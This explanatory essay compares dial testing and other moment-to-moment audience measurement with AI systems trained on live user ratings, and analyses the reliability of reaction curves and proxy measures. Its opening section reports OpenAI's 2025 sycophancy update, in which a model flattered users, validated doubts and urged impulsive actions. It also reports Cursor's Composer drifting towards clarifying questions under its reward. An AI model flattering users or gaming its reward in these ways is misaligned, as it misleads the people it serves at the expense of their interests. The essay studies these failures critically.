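# What Moment-to-Moment Audience Testing Predicts About AI Trained on Live Human Reactions

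## Two ways of learning from an audience's reactions

Moment-to-moment testing records an audience's reactions continuously while it watches or listens, instead of asking for one verdict afterwards. Radio researchers in the United States began it in the late 1930s, and broadcasters, advertisers and political consultants have used it ever since to decide what to keep, cut or rewrite. In the dial test, a common form, each person turns a dial or moves a slider to show approval or interest, and the group's average setting at each moment is plotted as a reaction curve. Some companies that build AI systems now use a similar method, live-reaction training, in which they collect users' ratings, clicks and follow-up messages and update the system on them. Moment-to-moment testing has almost ninety years of history and live-reaction training only a few. Whether the history of the first can be used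 to predict the future of the second depends on what the two have in common.

A political dial session usually seats 30 to 40 people, according to Public Opinion Strategies, an American polling firm that runs such sessions on campaign advertisements and speeches. The pollster John Nienstedt describes a typical job in *Nathan Fletcher and Losing The Air War*. Kevin Faulconer's campaign for mayor of San Diego showed rough cuts of its television advertisements to voters with dials. The campaign already knew from surveys that a former mayor, Jerry Sanders, was Faulconer's best messenger. The consultants used the curve of the voters' dial ratings to work out how to present the two men together, then reworked the advertisements.

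OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the signals used to train the model. Within days of release, staff could see that the model had become more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The company judged that the ratings had probably amplified the problem, but we can't tell from the rollback how much they contributed, because it removed several other changes at the same time.

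### The loop

Both cases follow the same cycle. People react to some content, their reactions are recorded and reduced to a score, the score is used to change the content, and people react to the changed version. In San Diego, the content was a television spot and the score was a curve. At OpenAI, the content was a model's answers, the score combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other signals, and the changed content was everything the updated model wrote afterward.

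Nienstedt reports no second session on the recut advertisements, so the San Diego case may cover only one cycle of testing and revision. Bill Clinton's 1996 re-election campaign repeated the same cycle many times, using questionnaires instead of dials. Its pollsters, Mark Penn and Doug Schoen, distrusted small focus groups. They showed draft advertisements to voters one at a time in shopping malls and questioned them before and after. Time's *Masters of the Message* reports that this method could reach 200 viewers in an evening. According to Time, when the campaign of Clinton's opponent, Bob Dole, attacked, the Clinton team refined and retested its replies until viewers felt better about the President than they had before seeing the attack.

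Dial testing and AI training differ in who makes the changes. After a dial test, a person decides whether to act on the scores. John Baggaley, who studied educational television, once had to restrain a producer from firing a presenter on the spot because the readings dipped whenever the man appeared. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, retells the episode and gives Baggaley's reasoning that a presenter with low visual appeal may still teach well. In AI training, an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. People choose the signals and can refuse to release a whole version, as OpenAI could have done when some of its expert testers found the new model slightly off, but nobody drafts or approves the thousands of small changes within it.

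Speed does not cleanly separate the two. OpenAI had made five major updates to this model in about a year. Mercury Analytics, a research firm, advertises that it dial-tested four to eight new campaign videos a day, with 100 respondents each, so that strategists could make same-day decisions. On those figures, the campaign's loop was much faster. The fast AI loops are in programming tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor can release a new version of its coding assistant, Composer, as often as every five hours. For Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, a round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab also handles over 400 million requests a day, a far larger scale than any dial session.

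A broadcast is the same for everybody, and an average can conceal a divided audience. Time reported in the early 1940s that early researchers had tested a radio programme of swing music whose announcements parodied pompous programme notes. They found two kinds of listener, each enjoying about half of it. One group came for the music and missed the joke, while the other came for the joke. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot composes each answer for one person and may draw on a stored memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, without evidence that it does so broadly. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. For now, most of the tailoring happens in the answers, while users share one underlying model.

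### What the score stands for

A dial reading or a thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as benefit to the person. An outcome measure is a separate check on what the content was meant to achieve, such as learning, a vote, a purchase or later wellbeing. The two are easy to confuse. Nienstedt's firm also tested an introductory video by a rival candidate, Nathan Fletcher. The average reading reached 80 after the 40-second mark and stayed there, even among conservatives, and Nienstedt concluded that the video was devastatingly effective, since "the dials don't lie". Fletcher finished third, but he never broadcast the video in full, so the vote did not test the reading.

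An early attempt to use push buttons in classrooms ran into the same gap. The researchers gave the two buttons various meanings, such as "understand" and "don't understand", or "important" and "unimportant", but only one pair produced consistent results: "I am getting what I want" and "I am not getting what I want". Schmidt (2006), in *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*, concludes that the device tracked the immediate wants of the person tested and gave little guidance towards the tester's own goals. That suited a radio network better than a school. OpenAI made a similar admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on its faulty update. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is probably a closer proxy but still a proxy.

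In AI training, the score becomes a reward, the number that the system is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning, the system tries various actions, each action receives a reward, and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Cursor's engineers give a simplified example from Tab, in which an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A system that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four, even though nobody programs that threshold directly.

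An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It reliably shows which version did better on the measures the company chose, but nothing else. OpenAI ran one before the April release, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These were similar to the signal used in training, so a model that pleased people too much would pass.

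Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes the target. Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose each version of an advertisement has a real effect on voters and a surface charm, which vary independently on bell curves of the same width, and the dial reading is their sum. A version that reads ten points above average will then, on average, be five points above average in effect and five in charm. Picking the top scorer out of a hundred versions still gets a better advertisement, on average, than picking at random, but the reading overstates how much better, and the overstatement grows with the number of versions.

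In the worse case, charm makes the advice worse. If praising a bad plan earns a thumbs-up, then beyond some point a higher score means a worse adviser. Baggaley noticed in 1987, in a remark Mitchell quotes, that a programme can hold a consistently high moment-by-moment rating while obviously failing in its main objective. He was describing a gap between rating and success that exists before anybody tries to raise the rating. Goodhart's law applies when repeated selection then favours the versions in which that gap is widest.

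Over many rounds, repeated selection on a proxy can cause drift, a gradual change in content or behaviour that nobody chose as a goal. In one small example, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward stopped the habit from growing. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen precipitously if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

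Manipulation is a more serious worry than drift, which need not harm anyone. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, not by giving them reasons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot could persuade them not to invest without manipulating them, by explaining how such investments fail and which terms of the lease to check. It would be manipulating them if it invented a deadline or played on their fear of looking timid, even if the investment later turned out well.

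Much professional message-testing falls between these. In a December 2003 interview for PBS's *The Persuaders*, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz credited the phrase "death tax" with winning 75 per cent support for abolishing a tax that the public had been willing to keep when it was called the "estate tax". Luntz called the phrase a clarification because people know what it means to be taxed at death. But it arguably suggests a tax on everyone who dies, when most estates owe nothing. Luntz ruled out lying but accepted almost anything else, including bringing people to tears. The definition above is stricter, because a message can exploit a weakness in judgement without saying anything false.

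### From push buttons to live training

In 1937, Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton began work on their Program Analyzer. Lazarsfeld was an Austrian social scientist who directed a radio research project funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, and Stanton was a psychologist at the broadcaster CBS. Listeners held one button for liking and another for disliking, and pens recorded the presses on a moving paper tape. By 1944, two commercial agencies were using the device on a large scale (Lazarsfeld and Stanton 1944, in *Radio Research 1942-1943*). Time reported that in the mid-1940s NBC filled a studio with 300 listeners who rated a programme good, fair or poor about every 30 seconds. Theatre testing brought the method to television. Around 1966, a Los Angeles company was inviting passers-by to free previews and giving them dials, while CBS ran similar screenings with buttons. Time reported that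 CBS had dropped the actress Chris Noel from a new comedy because the graph fell sharply whenever she appeared, and that the producers of ABC's *That Girl* had ordered rewrites to suit the readings. The Los Angeles company was also about to attach electrodes to viewers' fingers. Such instruments dated from earlier in the century, and the trade that grew out of them, now called neuromarketing, also uses brain, eye and facial measurements.

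Electronic dials and regular political use came in the 1980s. In an account quoted in Porchlight Books' *Speaking of the State of the Union*, a former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan recalled 40 or 50 voters turning dials from 0 to 10 during a State of the Union address, with their average drawn as a line over the text of the speech. *The invention of ‘quantifiably safe Rhetoric’*, an essay on Reagan's pollster Richard Wirthlin, traces the use of Wirthlin's version, PulseLines, through Reagan's second term. In June 2007 CNN showed the curve live beneath its online broadcast of a primary debate, and it expanded the practice in 2008 and 2012. Debate broadcasts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain have also shown the curve, which viewers often call "the worm". The AI cases are much more recent. OpenAI's faulty update dates from April 2025, and Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's description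 of its five-hour cycle to March 2026.

### When the past is a guide

Evidence that dial tests and AI training share a mechanism would justify predicting one from the other, but a resemblance alone would not. The mechanism is that versions vary, those that draw better reactions shape the next round, and some of what draws a good reaction doesn't serve the purpose or works against it. Selection is documented in both. According to Porchlight Books, passages of a speech that earn a 10 on the dials go into one marketing campaign after another, and Jackson and colleagues describe an algorithm that reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

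The gap between reaction and purpose varies, and it has to be shown case by case. Cursor can check later whether an edit is still in the user's code, but a company whose chatbot gives marriage advice usually has no comparable check. Some findings about dial tests also depend on a different mechanism. Viewers who see a curve of strangers' reactions on screen may move towards those strangers' opinions, but a person talking to a chatbot ordinarily doesn't see other users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

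## How reactions are recorded and turned into a curve

To produce a reaction curve, researchers must decide what viewers have to do, how often to take readings and how to combine them. Any peak in the curve therefore comes only partly from the programme, and the rest comes from the device, the analyst or chance.

### Buttons, dials and sliders

In Columbia University's interview *Frank Stanton*, the Program Analyzer's co-inventor recalls that it had two buttons, green for liking and red for disliking. Listeners only had to know whether they liked what they were hearing, and they pressed neither button if they were indifferent. The paper tape moved at a steady rate, so a researcher could measure along it to see when each press came. Mitchell describes early versions with three buttons and says each listener pressed one every couple of seconds.

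Later push-button systems let researchers choose how long a press counts. In what Baggaley (1987), in *Continual Response Measurement*, calls reset mode, a press counts only while the person holds the button down. In latched mode, it counts until the person presses a different button. Baggaley's portable system could register a change every quarter of a second, but he sampled responses to the 1980 debate between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan only every four seconds. About two dozen viewers in St John's, Newfoundland, watched at home and pressed "Carter", "Reagan" or "don't know" to show who they thought was winning the most votes at that moment. They put Carter ahead before he had spoken, and they were guessing at other people's reactions rather than reporting their own.

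A dial always works in latched mode. On the Perception Analyzer, which dates from 1985, each person turns a knob left or right and a console reads every dial once a second, according to *The Tech Behind Political Message Testing* by Dialsmith, which makes the system. Dialsmith says groups range from 10 to 500 people. The ends of the scale can mean like and dislike, agree and disagree or, on the dials in a Los Angeles theatre described in Time's *Television*, "very dull" and "very good". Each person has to remember what the ends mean for the whole session. In 2014 Dialsmith added an online version, where people drag an on-screen slider with a mouse or a finger. The software also reads the slider every second, but it can't produce a live curve because respondents watch recordings at different times.

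Academic researchers have also moved the buttons onto viewers' own phones and computers. In *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021) used a web application called the Debat-O-Meter during three televised debates before German state elections. Viewers at home rated each candidate from "++" to "−−". The application worked in reset mode, and the researchers counted every second without a press as a neutral rating of 0.

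### Meters and sensors

Other instruments need no deliberate response. The research company A. C. Nielsen fitted a small box called the Audimeter inside household radios. It recorded every turn of the switch and dials on a moving tape, as Time's *Radio* reported when the first one went into a Chicago home. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1949) described a CBS system that graphed the percentage of sets tuned to each station from moment to moment. A household meter registers a real choice, since anyone who retunes loses the programme. But it can't show who made it, or whether anyone was still in the room.

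Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, usually one to three seconds after something arousing. Papastefanou (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device*, measured electrical resistance, the inverse of conductance, with a wristband that viewers put on 15 minutes before a televised debate. The band took 100 readings a second, which Papastefanou averaged into one reading per second. The signal shows how aroused somebody is, but delight and anger look much the same. Facial coding can show whether a reaction is positive or negative. Software estimates the movement of facial muscles from video, typically at 25 or 30 frames a second, while the viewer sits facing a camera. This works less well when viewers keep a nearly blank face, as people watching a screen often do.

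Duane Varan, who runs the research firm MediaScience, argues that such measures detect reactions that dials miss. In the 2012 vice-presidential debate between Joe Biden and Paul Ryan, the dials showed many strong moments for both men. Varan says skin conductance showed a single turning point, when Biden mocked Ryan for comparing himself with Jack Kennedy. Supporters of the two parties had reacted similarly until then, he says, but afterwards the Democrats were far more energised. Varan sells such measurements and gives no sample size, and an analyst who searches a whole debate for a turning point afterwards will usually find one. He also reports that in 2016 Democrats' facial expressions turned negative whenever Hillary Clinton spoke, which he interprets as discomfort with their candidate. But a frown during an exchange about her e-mails might equally express annoyance at the subject.

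An eye tracker uses a camera, usually with infrared light, to record which part of a shot a viewer is looking at, from about 30 to over 1,000 times a second. The viewer first looks at a series of dots to calibrate the software. With small children, television researchers got a rougher measure by showing competing pictures on a distractor screen and seeing whether the children looked away. Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp hundreds of times a second. Blinks and jaw movements produce larger voltages than most brain activity does, so the viewer has to keep fairly still. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood oxygen across the brain about once every one or two seconds. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the activity that causes it, and the viewer has to lie motionless in a noisy scanner. None of these instruments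 measures approval directly. An analyst infers it from a pattern that has accompanied approval in other studies, but the same pattern may accompany other states as well.

### Dials against buttons

Most research on political debates uses dials or buttons, and the choice affects the curve. *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013) points out that a dial gives an unbroken record on a graded scale. But the person has to weigh good and bad impressions against each other to choose one setting. Buttons can record praise and criticism separately, and they show which moments were strong enough to provoke a press. With either device, a lack of input is ambiguous. If a dial hasn't moved for a minute, the person holding it may still feel the same or may have forgotten about it. People who don't press a button may be neutral, absorbed, or doing something else. The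 thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers have the same problem, because most answers get neither.

Baggaley thought buttons were less prone to error than dials. He wrote that dial users overshoot and undershoot because of habituation and anticipation. In habituation, someone who has been turning the dial upwards tends to carry on after the feeling has levelled off. In anticipation, the person responds to what seems to be coming. Varan reports something similar among supposedly undecided voters, many of whom began turning their dials before the candidate had made the argument. Baggaley based his claim that buttons keep these errors small on general psychophysics rather than on a trial comparing the two devices, and his own Carter viewers show that people can anticipate with buttons too.

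The order in which people see material affects their scores, whatever the device. Baggaley cites a study in which advertisements at the start of a test sequence almost always scored better than those shown later. A weak scene may avoid a low score because the programme is popular, while a decent scene scores lower when it follows several bad ones. It is also hard to tell whether people are judging a scene by itself or against the one before. A press on "fairly good" could express mild approval, or great relief after something dreadful. Researchers can shuffle advertisements so that each is sometimes shown first, but they can't shuffle the scenes of a drama or the answers in a live debate.

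The rating task also has to suit the people doing it. When Baggaley and a colleague gave Newfoundland fishermen four buttons ranging from "good" to "poor", the men used almost only the two extremes, mostly "good". A second group had just two buttons to hold down and used them without difficulty, sometimes for minutes at a time. In another test, 96 children aged three to six rated cartoon characters with a smile button and a frown button, and only the three-year-olds gave doubtful data.

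Rating can also interfere with watching. In two experiments, Maier showed students excerpts from a 2009 debate in Schleswig-Holstein. Some used dials, some used buttons and some just watched. In a calm exchange, the devices did not harm memory. When the candidates argued fiercely, students using either device remembered less than those who just watched. On average, participants denied that operating the device had distracted them.

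### From readings to a curve

If 40 people watch a half-hour programme with dials running from 0 to 100, and each dial is recorded once a second, the analyst has 72,000 readings to turn into one curve.

One mildly content viewer may set the dial at 70 and another at 50, so the analyst may subtract each person's baseline, which is their starting position or average. Skin conductance needs this step because resting levels vary so much between people. But the correction also hides steady enthusiasm, because a viewer who holds the dial at 90 throughout ends up with a flat curve at zero.

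The next step is to correct for delay, because a person has to hear a sentence, form a view and move a hand before the reaction is recorded. When Waldvogel and colleagues assigned presses to speakers, they extended each speaking turn by five seconds to include late presses. Home viewing adds another delay, since a broadcast reaches satellite and cable viewers at different times. *Heuristic Synchronization of Real-Time Response Data* (Weishaupt, Feiten and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that estimates each viewer's delay from the responses. Without such a correction, a peak can be matched to the wrong sentence or to the other candidate.

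Smoothing then removes jitter. Waldvogel and colleagues used a five-second moving average, which replaces each value with the mean over five neighbouring seconds. This also flattens real but brief reactions, so a ten-point jump that lasts two seconds shrinks to four points.

Finally, the analyst averages the responses across the whole group or parts of it. At Texas Tech University, software did this live during the 2012 debates, splitting responses on screen by party or gender, according to *Researchers measure debate reactions in real time* (2012). The analyst then compares the curve with the recording to find the words or shots at each peak and dip. This works best when there is a specific claim to check, and much less well when the analyst starts from the highest peak and looks for a cause. For example, in a 2005 election debate, Gerhard Schröder, then German chancellor, declared his love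 for his wife, and politicians and pundits were sure that it had moved the audience. Maier reports that the curves showed no particular reaction.

### How big a peak has to be

If the 40 dial settings at a given second have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the group's average) of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√40, or about 3.2 points. The standard error is the typical gap between the group's average and the average of the population it came from. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or roughly ±6 points, so a group average of 55 is compatible with a population whose average is 50, the neutral setting.

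Differences between subgroups are harder to detect. If the analyst compares 20 women with 20 men, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 6.3 points, so the two lines must be about 12 points apart at a given moment for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold applies only if the analyst picked the moment in advance. A half-hour programme has 1,800 seconds, and even if the men and women had identical tastes, a gap of 12 points or more would be expected in about 5% of them, or 90 seconds. Because a dial stays where its holder leaves it, readings barely change from one second to the next, so these chance gaps cluster into a few sustained stretches, which look far more like real reactions than 90 separate one-second gaps would. To keep the risk of even one false gap in the whole programme at 5%, the analyst would need a threshold of about 23 points,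 assuming people in effect make a fresh judgement every ten seconds.

A rise or fall within one group is easier to detect because each person is their own control. If the 40 people's settings at two moments correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the change is 20 × √0.4/√40, or 2 points, so a drop of 4 points between two moments chosen in advance is large enough to detect. Baggaley defended his small Carter–Reagan panel on similar grounds. A session with 40 people is therefore more useful for judging whether they liked one line less than another than for estimating what voters at large thought of either.

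CNN used its 2012 dial group for the harder job. Mitchell recounts that after the first debate between Mitt Romney and Barack Obama, the presenter Erin Burnett told viewers that among the network's 39 undecided voters, Romney had seven of the very high-scoring moments and Obama about four. If each of eleven such moments had been equally likely to go to either man, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 55% of the time, so the count is no evidence that either man did better. With 39 people and the same spread as in the example, the curve would have had a margin of about ±6.

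These margins also assume a random sample, but dial groups are seldom random, and adding volunteers doesn't fix that. A German field study of the 2017 chancellor debate, the basis of *All I do is win, no matter what* (2023), had 5,660 participants, so on the same assumptions its margin would be about half a point. But *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement on the Reliability and Validity* reports that more than 60 per cent of those who described their interest in politics called it strong or very strong. The half-point margin would therefore apply only to the average of an unusually political audience.

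### Would another audience draw the same curve?

The most direct test of a curve is whether a second, similar audience reproduces it. Researchers calculate the correlation between the two curves, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Published correlations cover almost the whole range.

| Comparison | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half tests of the Program Analyzer, 1940s | 0.80 to 0.99 | Papastefanou |
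| The same people a week later, with a different rating task | 0.53 on average | Papastefanou |
| Dials and buttons, separate audiences, a 2002 German debate | 0.39 overall, up to 0.69 in key passages | Maier |
| Online sliders and physical dials, randomly assigned groups | 0.77 | Waldvogel and colleagues |
| Random halves of one home audience, three German state debates in 2017 | 0.68, 0.71 and 0.32 (medians) | Waldvogel and colleagues |

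Maier takes the 0.39 correlation, along with the higher figures at key passages, as a sign that both devices measure reliably. Papastefanou objects that other researchers have called such correlations large when the usual standards would rate them low to moderate. A correlation of 0.39 means that the two curves share about 15% of their variation, which is too little to treat them as interchangeable. The figure may understate how closely the devices agree, though, since the audiences and instructions also differed. The 0.77 correlation comes from a cleaner comparison and suggests that the hardware is not the main problem.

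Comparing random halves of an audience isolates the effect of who happens to be in the group. Waldvogel and colleagues had about 265 viewers in each of the first two debates and 173 in the third. They split each audience in half at random 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' curves each time. They had set 0.6 as the lowest acceptable correlation, and the results led them to reject their hypothesis that the curves would be reliable. The curves were least reliable for the third debate, in Lower Saxony. Its viewers pressed a button only once every 38 seconds on average, against every 10 seconds in the best case, so the whole audience produced between four and five presses a second, covering two candidates and the moderators.

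The researchers also repeated the exercise without the young men who dominated their samples. That left 81, 68 and 48 people, so each half was about the size of a dial session or smaller. The average correlations were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.15. Dials would probably produce higher correlations than these sparse button presses, because every person supplies a reading every second. Still, these groups are the closest here in size to the ones consultants use, and the results suggest that many of the bumps on a consultant's curve would not recur with a different 40 people.

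The reliability of a curve depends on the programme's content as well as the size of the group. Mitchell notes that Horace Schwerin, an advertising executive who tested the Program Analyzer in 1940, warned that programmes made up of similar items need larger groups. A little algebra shows why. If a programme's true curve has variance *V* over time, and averaging *n* people's ratings, each with a random standard deviation of 20 points, adds noise of variance 400/*n*, the curves from two such groups will correlate at *V*/(*V* + 400/*n*). With 20 people in each group, the correlation is 0.83 if the true curve has a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.31 if it has one of 3 points. A curve is therefore least reliable for a fairly even programme, where an editor is most tempted to read meaning into small bumps.

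Many favourable reports use a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who press "good" often in one part of the programme also do so in the others. To calculate it, the researcher cuts the programme into *k* segments, counts each person's presses in every segment and finds the average correlation *r* between segments. Alpha is then about *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Papastefanou ran three studies with viewers at home, with 33, 18 and 18 participants. Alpha was above 0.9 in the first two and ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 in the third, a post-election discussion among six politicians. But the first study had 45 one-minute segments, and with that many, an average correlation of only 0.2 is enough to produce its alpha of 0.92.

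Alpha can even be high because viewers are ignoring the content. Loyal supporters who press "good" whenever their candidate speaks give consistent responses that don't show which sentence worked. Waldvogel and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data illustrate it. In Lower Saxony, alpha was between 0.92 and 0.96 for both candidates, but the curves from random halves of the same audience correlated at 0.32. *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement* found that reliability in the 5,660-person study varied with people's political involvement but still met the field's usual standards. That is reassuring about large studies on people's own phones, but it is weak evidence about a room of 40, because averaging over thousands of people removes noise that remains in a small group's average.

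### What an average hides

Suppose that 4 of the 40 people find a scene appalling and turn their dials down by 50 points, while the other 36 don't move theirs. The average falls by 5 points, as it would if all 40 people were very slightly bored and turned their dials down by 5. An editor would want to know which had happened, but the curve is the same in both cases. The standard deviation is different, rising from 20 to about 25 in the first case and staying at 20 in the second. If half the audience goes up by 20 points and the other half goes down by 20, the average doesn't change. An analyst can detect both the appalled minority and the split audience from the same data by plotting the standard deviation, or the lowest tenth of settings, beside the average. Similarly, a small number of badly served users would barely lower a chatbot's average rating.

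Baggaley found that a Canadian anti-smoking film divided its audience. Average approval among the 93 adults climbed steadily, but the 45 smokers, the film's intended audience, were substantially more negative than the 48 non-smokers from an early stage. Across this film and three others, smokers' ratings fell when they saw a white coat or a lung X-ray and rose when the film gave practical tips on quitting. After some of the films, they were more militant about their right to smoke than before. The researchers also tried several other splits, and those by sex and age showed few significant differences. Testing several splits can produce a difference by chance, but the groups of smokers and non-smokers were large enough for a proper analysis, and the studies of the other three films supported the conclusions.

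Even a curve for the right subgroup doesn't show why its members reacted as they did. Coleman, Moss and Martinez-Perez complain in *Studying Real-Time Audience Responses to Political Messages* that such methods collect positive and negative responses without examining the reasons for them. Baggaley's best example is a film about the Canadian seal hunt, shown to 19 high-school students in Newfoundland. When a seal was killed on screen, the number pressing "good" halved, and the drop was sharpest among the seven girls. Four of them came from sealing families and disapproved almost unanimously, although their other answers showed that they approved of the hunt. They were afraid that the public would see the film and think their fathers barbaric, but their reaction had looked like squeamishness. Baggaley says four people are far too few to support a general conclusion, but in this case the students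 confirmed the explanation when the researchers asked them the next morning.

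## What a reaction curve predicts about later choices

Even if a second audience reproduced a reaction curve exactly, the curve could still be a poor guide to what the client wants to know, such as how people will vote, what they will buy or whether pupils will remember a lesson. Curves best predict the verdict that the same viewers give on the whole programme a minute later. There is much less evidence that they predict what those viewers will learn or do. Predicting the behaviour of millions of people outside the test audience is harder still, though most clients are paying for that.

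Most of the studies report correlations. A correlation is easier to judge as the chance that, of two advertisements picked at random, the one with the higher reading will also do better on the outcome that matters. If both measures follow bell curves, that chance is 50% at a correlation of 0, 60% at 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.8.

### The viewer's own verdict

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested whether viewers judge a film by adding up its moments, so that a second minute of pleasure makes a pleasant film better. The 32 participants were students at Berkeley. The test films were 12 short clips without a plot, six pleasant (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant (such as a medical film of an amputation). Each student saw half of them in full and only about the first third of the others. The students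 moved a slider continuously to show how they felt, and after each film they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

The researchers took the most extreme reading from each person's curve and the average over the last ten seconds. Their sum correlated with the verdict at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. The film's length correlated at only 0.13 and 0.25, and it added almost no predictive value beyond the peak and the end. People who saw 29 seconds of waves breaking on a beach gave the film 51 out of 100 on average. Those who saw 100 seconds gave it 45, although their average reading stayed positive throughout. With only 16 viewers for each version, the six-point gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra 71 seconds of mild pleasure raised the film's rating.

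Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Kahneman and another colleague had already seen the pattern when people judged somebody else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. People judged a series of 2, 5, 8 and 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5 and 8, even though it only added five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total, 19 against 15, but a lower average of its peak and end, 6 against 8, which fits what people said. But the average of all its ratings is also lower, 4.75 against 5, so this example can't show that peaks and endings have any special weight.

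The wider evidence doesn't clearly show that the peak and end predict later verdicts better than the average does, either. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results and found that the peak and end correlated with later verdicts at 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.66. The average of all the moments did about equally well, and length had essentially no effect. The results cover many kinds of experience, including working days, so the figure for television may differ. The average of a reaction curve is probably enough to predict the verdict. With a correlation of about 0.58, the experience with the higher average would get the better verdict in about 70% of pairs.

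The shape of the curve also seems to matter for advertisements. Across three studies, *Patterns of Affective Reactions to Advertisements* (Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett, 1997) found that viewers' overall judgements depended mostly on the peak and the final moment, and that viewers also preferred advertisements whose readings improved quickly. Length mattered little, although longer advertisements had an advantage if they built towards a peak. The second study repeated the result under more realistic viewing conditions and found that viewers' better memory of the ending did not fully explain it. The third study varied length experimentally and found that extra seconds could raise or lower the overall judgement, depending on how they changed the peak and the ending.

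If the same holds for chatbots, a user's rating at the end of a long conversation will depend little on how much time it took. Somebody who spent two hours on a question that needed ten minutes could still rate the conversation highly if it had a good moment and ended well.

Moving the slider does not seem to have distorted the verdicts much. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students watch the same films without sliders and rank them at the end of an hour's session. Among students who knew in advance that they would rank the films, the average rankings correlated with the earlier verdicts at 0.81 for pleasant films and 0.86 for unpleasant ones. The rankings of students who got no warning correlated with the forewarned group's at 0.85 for unpleasant films, but at only about 0.64 for pleasant ones, based on the published averages. So verdicts on pleasant material, which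 is what most advertisers make, may shift within the hour.

In political debates, the verdict is usually who viewers think won, and party loyalty predicts that quite well even without dial readings. Papastefanou reviews a German team's analysis of two audiences for the same debate. In one, the readings predicted the perceived winner so well that party loyalty added nothing significant. In the other, the readings had no significant effect. Papastefanou suspects that the setting explains the different results, but two audiences are too few to tell.

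Anyone who wants viewers' overall verdict can ask them for it, so a reaction curve isn't needed for that, even when it predicts the verdict well. The curve adds the location of the good and bad moments, which makes it useful for editing. Its value then depends on whether the verdict is worth improving.

### Appeal and teaching

The producer whom Baggaley stopped from firing a presenter may have had accurate readings, but they measured only the presenter's appeal. A fair test of his teaching would have measured pupils' knowledge before and after lessons, and compared how much they learned from him with how much they learned from a more popular presenter.

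As Mitchell quotes him, Baggaley thought it "debatable" how far moment-by-moment appeal can predict overall learning, and he rated the inferential value of such data, taken alone, as "actually very low". He did not claim that unpopular presenters teach better, and he warned that people are tempted to give peaks and troughs instant labels, such as "low presenter credibility", that may be quite wrong.

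Edits that improve audience reactions could plausibly reduce learning. Suppose a mathematics programme has one hard step, and the dial readings drop when it arrives because following it takes effort. An editor who cuts the step will raise the curve and the average verdict, but pupils will leave without learning what they came to learn. But a dip may instead show that the explanation is bad, and then rewriting it would improve both the ratings and the learning. The readings are the same in both cases, so only a test of what pupils learned could distinguish them.

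The evidence for brain recordings is somewhat better. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, cite earlier work in which similar brain activity across viewers accompanied remembering what they had watched. But people can remember a programme without understanding it, and a memorable advertisement may teach them nothing. The fullest evidence on learning comes from children's television, where researchers measured attention and learning separately.

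### What the same person does next

Researchers have seldom checked what dial users later bought or how they voted. Papastefanou quotes a 2009 review by Maurer and Reinemann, two specialists in the method, who knew of no empirical study on whether its results carry over to natural settings. Two later studies examined whether the act of rating changes people's responses, but both used an audience in a room, as did all the earlier studies that Papastefanou found.

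The test setting may affect ratings considerably. People who sign up to rate a debate know days in advance that they will be judging it, and they probably pay closer attention than someone at home with a newspaper. Papastefanou also cites research showing that the presence of others raises arousal and strengthens habitual responses. People with firm opinions might then rate their candidate more emphatically than they would alone, while people without them might press more often and less consistently. If so, the readings would be least dependable for undecided voters, whom consultants most want to measure. But this is an inference from general psychology, and Papastefanou does not directly compare the same people alone and in company.

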